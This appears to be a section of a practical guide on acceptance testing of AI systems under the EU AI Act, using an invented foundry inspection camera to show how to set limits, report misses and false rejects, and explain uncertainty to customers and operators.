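Harmonised standards are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into specifications a supplier can follow. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them. The Commission checks each one against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that publication gives the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

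The robustness standard is still at an early stage. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, listed accuracy and robustness together as Part 2 of a planned series. Part 2 now covers transparency and Part 4 covers accuracy, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* and its companion page. DIN records that robustness became a separate project, prEN 18229-5, on 4 August 2026.

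On one of its pages, DIN still gives prEN 18229-2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below it is about transparency. A purchaser who relies on that title and writes "robustness according to prEN 18229-2" into a contract could oblige the supplier to follow a standard on a different subject.

DIN dates the draft of Part 2 to January 2027, at least 16 months after work on it began. At that pace, a draft on robustness would appear around December 2027, when the first duties for high-risk AI systems start. It could come sooner if the working group can reuse material from the joint project.

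CEN and CENELEC (2025) have also shortened the procedure. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish the standard without a formal vote. They then address the enquiry comments in the next version. This gets standards to suppliers sooner, but the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. A purchaser who cites a first edition should check whether a revision is under way.

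One related standard, EN 18286:2026, already exists and covers quality management for the purposes of the AI Act. A supplier that follows it should have orderly procedures for developing and checking its systems. It is worth asking whether the supplier does, but the foundry can't learn from the answer how many cracks the camera misses.

### Which document answers which question

The table sorts the documents by six questions an acceptance contract has to settle, based on each document's stated scope. An empty cell means the purchaser should expect no help from that document on that question. The table leaves out IEEE 3119 because it covers the steps of a purchase, and prEN 18229-5 because it is only a project so far.

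| Document | Conditions | Metric | Limit | Data | Sample size | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Mathematical description of the disturbance | Proof, counterexample or no result | | | | |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Written domain and disturbances | Drop, failure rate or probability of failure | Set before the test; no number | Types of test set and ways to obtain them | | Reasons for limits and data |
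| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 | Chosen by risk | Test coverage | | Tests of data quality | | Templates from 29119-3 |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | | Names of quality characteristics | | | | |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | | Measures for classification | | | | |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | | | | Data quality | | |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in general | Supplier declares its own | "Appropriate"; no number | | | Accuracy in the instructions for use |
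| VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3.1 | | Separation of classes | Calculated for the sampling plan | Agreed acceptance sample | Calculated in an annex | |

The sample-size column has only one entry, from a guideline written for machine vision. No document in the limit column gives the 2% limit, so the foundry should attach the cost calculation for it to the contract. If the parties later disagree about what the limit was for, they can refer to the reasons they both signed.

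## How the results are explained to the customer

After the last run, the foundry's log holds almost 29,000 verdicts, and its management has to decide whether to accept the camera, accept it with restrictions, or refuse it. The report should make that decision possible for a reader who has never heard of AUROC. One page is enough if the full log is attached. (All figures for the foundry and the warehouse below are invented.)

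According to Vision Systems Design's *New standard instructs on acceptance of classifying machine vision systems* (2016), acceptance depends on whether the system performs as agreed and whether its different types of error stay within the agreed level of certainty. The customer's report therefore needs separate columns for misses and false rejects, with a limit for each and some measure of uncertainty, rather than a single accuracy figure. Designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (2020) hesitated to show lay users such figures, and thought performance information should help people judge whether a system is good enough for a particular purpose.

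### A report on one page

The parties tested 456 defective castings in each condition with the standard alloy and allowed four misses. The foundry could find only 313 defective castings of the lighter alloy, so the parties allowed two misses there. Every condition also included 2,000 good castings, and the camera could reject up to 47 of them.

*Recommended decision: accept with one restriction. The camera must not sort castings in light below 800 lux.*

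| Condition | Defects missed | Misses allowed | Good castings rejected, of 2,000 (47 allowed) | Likely range in production: misses per 1,000 defects (limit 20) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 of 456 | 4 | 31 | 0 to 10 | Pass |
| Dim light (400 lux) | 55 of 456 | 4 | 38 | 96 to 149 | **Fail** |
| Fast belt | 2 of 456 | 4 | 33 | 1 to 14 | Pass |
| Dirty lens | 3 of 456 | 4 | 40 | 2 to 17 | Pass |
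| Turned casting | 1 of 456 | 4 | 35 | 0 to 10 | Pass |
| Greasy surface | 2 of 456 | 4 | 44 | 1 to 14 | Pass |
| Lighter alloy | 0 of 313 | 2 | 36 | 0 to 10 | Pass |
| Dim, dirty lens, turned | 64 of 456 | 4 | 45 | 114 to 170 | **Fail** |
| Dim, greasy, lighter alloy | 41 of 313 | 2 | 46 | 101 to 167 | **Fail** |
| Fast, dirty lens, greasy | 4 of 456 | 4 | 46 | 3 to 20 | Pass |
| Fast, turned, lighter alloy | 1 of 313 | 2 | 37 | 0 to 15 | Pass |
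| Dirty lens, turned, greasy, lighter alloy | 2 of 313 | 2 | 47 | 1 to 20 | Pass |

*Not tested:*

- *moisture on cold castings (second test planned for winter)*
- *valve bodies other than 1 to 4*
- *deliberate attempts to deceive the camera*
- *a miss rate for cracks (the camera found all 15, but 15 are too few for a rate)*

The list of untested conditions belongs on the same page as the table, because a reader who doesn't see moisture mentioned will probably assume it causes no trouble.

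For a condition that passed, the upper end of the range matters most. With a dirty lens, the camera missed 3 of 456 defects, or about 7 per 1,000, but the true figure could be as high as 17 per 1,000. For a condition that failed, the lower end shows whether bad luck could explain the failure. In dim light, even the lower end is 96 per 1,000, nearly five times the limit, so the supplier can't blame an unlucky choice of castings.

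### Counts or percentages

A report that gives only a 2% miss rate doesn't show the customer how uncertain that figure is. The true rate could be as high as 5.1% if the system missed 3 of 149 cases, but only 2.7% if it missed 30 of 1,490.

It is less clear that counts are easier to understand. In *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020) gave 245 students and patients summaries of medical treatments, with some results as percentages and others as counts. Readers understood both equally well, so the format may hardly matter for a single rate.

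The format matters more when a reader has to combine several rates. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, tested 440 executives and business students on problems like the following. A company gets 30% of its material from supplier A and the rest from supplier B, and 15% of A's material and 10% of B's is defective. Participants had to work out what share of the defective material comes from A. With percentages, 19.7% of the answers were right. The other version used counts, with 45 of A's 300 items and 70 of B's 700 defective, which makes the correct answer 45 of 115, or 39%. With counts, 38.8% of the answers were right. Researchers call such counts natural frequencies because they are what someone would get by counting the items.

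When the foundry's inspectors pick up a rejected casting, they wonder whether it is defective. If the camera exactly meets both limits, 98 of the 395 castings it rejects that day are defective, or about one in four.

The counts are even easier to understand when drawn as a tree that starts with 10,000 castings, splits them into 100 defective and 9,900 good, and splits each group into passed and rejected. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of participants solved such problems from probabilities in a text, 22% from a tree of probabilities, 42% from counts in a text and 60% from a tree of counts. People also prefer this kind of diagram. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) summarises a study in which lay people struggled with the usual two-by-two table of right and wrong verdicts and liked a flow chart best.

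Still, many people fail even with counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites pooled results of about 4% correct answers with probabilities and 24% with counts, known as natural frequencies. One reason is that many people turn the counts back into probabilities before calculating (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*). The supplier should therefore do the calculation and print the result: "About one in four rejected castings is really defective."

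The format also affects how bad a result seems. People tend to find "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which advises against comparing figures with different denominators. The foundry's report therefore always gives the range per 1,000 defects, although the number of castings tested varies. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 students found natural frequencies easier to understand than likelihood ratios, which are more technical, but judged the same test to be less accurate when they saw the frequencies. This gives a supplier who wants to impress a reason to choose the harder format. The parties should agree on the format before the test so that neither side can pick the one that suits it.

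Asking customers whether the report was clear won't reveal whether they understood it. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody given percentages interpreted a test result correctly, compared with almost 30% of those given counts, yet both groups rated the information as equally useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers shouldn't rely on users' ratings of an explanation without an objective measure. The supplier could instead ask the foundry's buyer, "The camera has just rejected a casting. Is it more likely to be good or defective?" If the buyer says "defective", the report needs rewriting.

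### How people react to performance figures

A supplier can write that an inspection camera finds 98% of defects or that it misses 2%. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose, as buyers, between three systems. The more accurate systems revealed less about how they worked. Describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate had no significant effect on which system people chose. But those who saw accuracy rates thought their system more competent and trusted it slightly more, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

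The wording may matter more once people work with the system. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students sorted pictures of tissue with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type of picture. The error rate on those pictures was 13% among students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% among those who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who had read nothing about its accuracy. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that people should be told how often the system is wrong, in either wording. The foundry's report gives misses because the contract sets a limit on them.

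An overall accuracy figure doesn't help people much with individual cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most of them had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, and "80% correct" overall | 79.6% |
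| Suggestion, and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Suggestion, and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. This is an argument for reporting each condition separately, though the gains were small. But when the AI was wrong and the figure was high, people in these two groups were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only the suggestion. If the foundry's table shows a good result for greasy castings, an inspector may stop looking closely at them, even when the grease is thicker than it was in the tests.

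### Showing uncertainty and severity

Research on communicating an AI system's uncertainty has produced mixed results, and *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* suggests that the form of the message may be the reason. A range in counts is a cautious choice because the reader can compare it directly with the limit, which is in the same unit. The supplier doesn't need an interactive display, since *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found too little evidence to prefer one to a printed chart.

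The report shows that the camera fails at 400 lux, but not where the trouble starts. To find out, the testers run the same 456 castings at further light levels:

| Light | Defects missed, of 456 | Where this level lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lux | 1 | Usual range, 90% of castings |
| 800 lux | 1 | Lower end of the usual range |
| 700 lux | 2 | Dim; 7% of castings arrive at 600 to 799 lux |
| 600 lux | 4 | Dim |
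| 500 lux | 19 | Dim; 3% of castings arrive at 400 to 599 lux |
| 400 lux | 55 | Lower limit of the operating domain |
| 300 lux | 148 | Outside the domain |

On a chart, these results form a curve that stays flat down to about 600 lux and rises steeply below that. Without annotations, a manager would mainly notice the 148 misses at 300 lux, where the camera isn't supposed to sort anything. The supplier should shade the usual range, mark the edge of the domain and draw a line at four misses. *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), a set of guidelines for presenting models to experts in other fields, recommends annotating charts like this, adding comparisons, and pointing out outliers with their known or plausible causes. If somebody has checked the missed castings and confirmed the cause, the supplier could usefully add the note "Below 600 lux, small pores no longer stand out from the surface" beside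 the curve.

### Four common misreadings

A camera that passes may still miss a few defects, and the test covers only the listed conditions. Some customers will read a pass as a promise that the camera gets every casting right, so the supplier could say: "The camera passed in nine conditions. It will still miss a defect now and then, and we don't know how well it works in conditions that aren't on the list."

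"95% confidence" describes how well the test protects the foundry from accepting a bad camera. A plain way to explain this to the customer is, "If a camera really missed 20 of every 1,000 defects, only about 5 in 100 tests like this one would let it through." The customer may mistake the 95% for the camera's accuracy, but the camera found 455 of 456 defects in normal conditions, or 99.8%. A camera that found only 95% would miss about 23 and fail.

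The zero in the row for the lighter alloy is also easy to misread, because people repeating the result in a meeting tend to shorten "no misses seen" to "no misses". About 30 defective castings of this alloy pass the camera each day, so if the miss rate is at the upper end of the range, the camera would miss one every three or four days. The supplier could say, "We saw no misses in 313 castings, but the camera could still be missing up to 10 in every 1,000."

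The fourth mistake is to assume that a good average means a good result in every condition. Even if the camera did as badly in all dim light as it does at 400 lux, its average miss rate in production would be about 1.4%, within the limit. A supplier who reported only that average would be truthful but would hide three failed conditions. It would be fairer to write, "In normal light the camera misses about 2 of every 1,000 defects, but at 400 lux it misses about 120."

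### Examples, heat maps and documents

Pictures of missed castings are probably the most useful addition to the table, because they let a foundry worker see whether a miss was a faint pore or a crack as long as a thumb. Showing only faint pores would make the camera look better than it is, while showing only obvious cracks would make it look worse. The supplier can avoid this by choosing the pictures at random from all the misses and printing the total number of misses beside them.

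A heat map colours the pixels that most influenced the system's output. Even if a pore is coloured red, the system may not have recognised it as a pore. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values inside image classifiers with random ones and found that some methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture and gave little information about what the model had learned.

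Explanations also don't reliably help people catch errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people had to accept or reject a computer's alignment of a flat image with a three-dimensional one. Their accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, was 55% alone, 71% with an AI's verdict, and 68% with the verdict plus explanations. They often overlooked the AI's mistakes. One study doesn't prove that explanations do harm, and Vicente and Matute describe the wider research as mixed. Still, the foundry has no reason to pay extra for heat maps as proof of quality.

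Heat maps can still suggest what to test. If the red area covers a chalk mark, a tester can wipe off the chalk and photograph the casting again. If the verdict changes, the chalk was affecting it.

A model card is a short, structured description of a model's intended use, testing by its developers, performance and limitations. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of many model cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 cards for popular models had passages on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Even a complete card can't cover how the model performs under the foundry's lamps, because it describes the model as it left the developer. The card helps the customer before the purchase, and the acceptance report can include it as background.

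In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), participants used either a card or a full report to write an email recommending for or against an AI system. They preferred the card and found it easier to use, although some thought it too simple for complex decisions. A one-page document to support the decision, with a longer annex explaining the doubts, would suit both groups.

That annex could take the form of an assurance case, which safety engineers use to link each claim to its evidence. For the foundry, a short version might look like this:

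| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The parties tested the camera that the foundry will use | Signed list of versions and settings | The next software update |
| The twelve conditions cover the hall | Domain table, maintenance log, talks with the night shift | Moisture in winter |
| The castings resemble those in production | Random draw from several weeks and moulds | Only 15 cracks |
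| The labels are correct | Two inspectors and a microscope | Pores very close to 0.8 mm |
| In nine conditions, the camera misses at most 2% of defects | Results table | Holds with 95% confidence, and not in dim light |

The conclusion holds only if every row is true. If the tested castings don't resemble those in production, the results table is correct but of little use. The third column is the one to read first, and a supplier who leaves it empty hasn't looked hard enough. Such an argument takes time to write, and a long one can impress readers by its length alone. It is worth the effort if a missed crack could injure somebody or if the parties expect a dispute.

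For the warehouse's language model, the report should separate wrong values from notes sent to a clerk. "Of 1,000 notes, the model read 960 correctly, sent 38 to a clerk and booked 2 with a wrong quantity" is much more useful than "96% correct", because only the last two notes put false numbers into the stock system. Examples work especially well here because anyone can compare a scanned note with the model's output. Instead of showing a heat map, the system can mark the place on the page that it reports as the source of the quantity, and a clerk can check that in seconds. A language model can also explain its answer in fluent sentences, but these are more output from the same model and don't show that the quantity is right.

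### Reporting a failed condition

A failed condition should stay in the table, in the same format as the others. The restriction then needs an entry of its own, with the trigger, the action, the consequences and the way to lift it:

*Below 800 lux, the light sensor stops the camera from sorting and diverts every casting to an inspector at a well-lit bench. This currently affects about 1,000 castings a day. The restriction ends when the camera has passed all three dim-light conditions with new castings.*

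The sensor was set to 400 lux, based on the domain table, so the supplier has to change the setting and the testers have to repeat the hand-over test. The restriction would be much weaker if it relied on someone noticing the poor light.

Management also needs to know how well the restricted arrangement works. About 10 defective castings a day arrive in dim light. At the miss rate measured at 400 lux, the camera would miss 1.2 of them. The foundry's inspectors would miss 0.5, or 5%, which is better but still above the 2% limit. Checking 1,000 castings also takes two and a half inspectors, at 400 castings each. "Accept with restrictions" can therefore be the expensive option, and a report without these figures would make it look like a harmless compromise.

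Based on the light series, a cheaper option would be to start the restriction at 600 lux, so that it affects only 300 castings a day, which one inspector can handle. But the parties would be choosing this boundary after looking at several results, which makes it more likely that the camera passes by luck, and they haven't tested the two combinations with dim light at 600 lux. They should confirm the new boundary with castings from a reserve set. A brighter lamp, followed by a retest, might solve the problem altogether.

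### What the operators should see

The results matter to the inspectors as well as the buyer, because the inspectors work with the camera every day. If nobody tells them that three out of four rejected castings are good, they may decide after a week that the camera is useless and start passing its rejects without checking them. They are also the first to notice a dim lamp or an unfamiliar stain, and can report it to the supplier if they know which conditions the test covered.

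Counts suit this audience. In a pilot trial, *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension*, people with less education remembered exact figures less well than people with more education when they read percentages, but about as well when they read counts (natural frequencies). Both groups understood the general message in either format.

A written warning alone will probably do little to help customers judge how far to trust the system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some first read an introduction showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change both the AI's output and its heat map, even though the lesion was the same. This had small and inconsistent effects on how well their trust matched the AI's performance.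 The set of cases each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in that match, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Part of this gap arises because the researchers measured trust against the AI's performance, which also differed between the sets. For trust itself, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%. People's judgement also did not improve over the 15 cases.

The foundry could give each inspector an hour with castings from the finished test, including some defective ones that the camera missed and some good ones that it rejected. The inspector judges each casting before seeing the camera's result and the microscope's measurement. A card beside the belt can show when the camera stops sorting, how many of its rejects are really defective, how dirty the lens may get, and whom to call about a casting that looks like nothing on the list.
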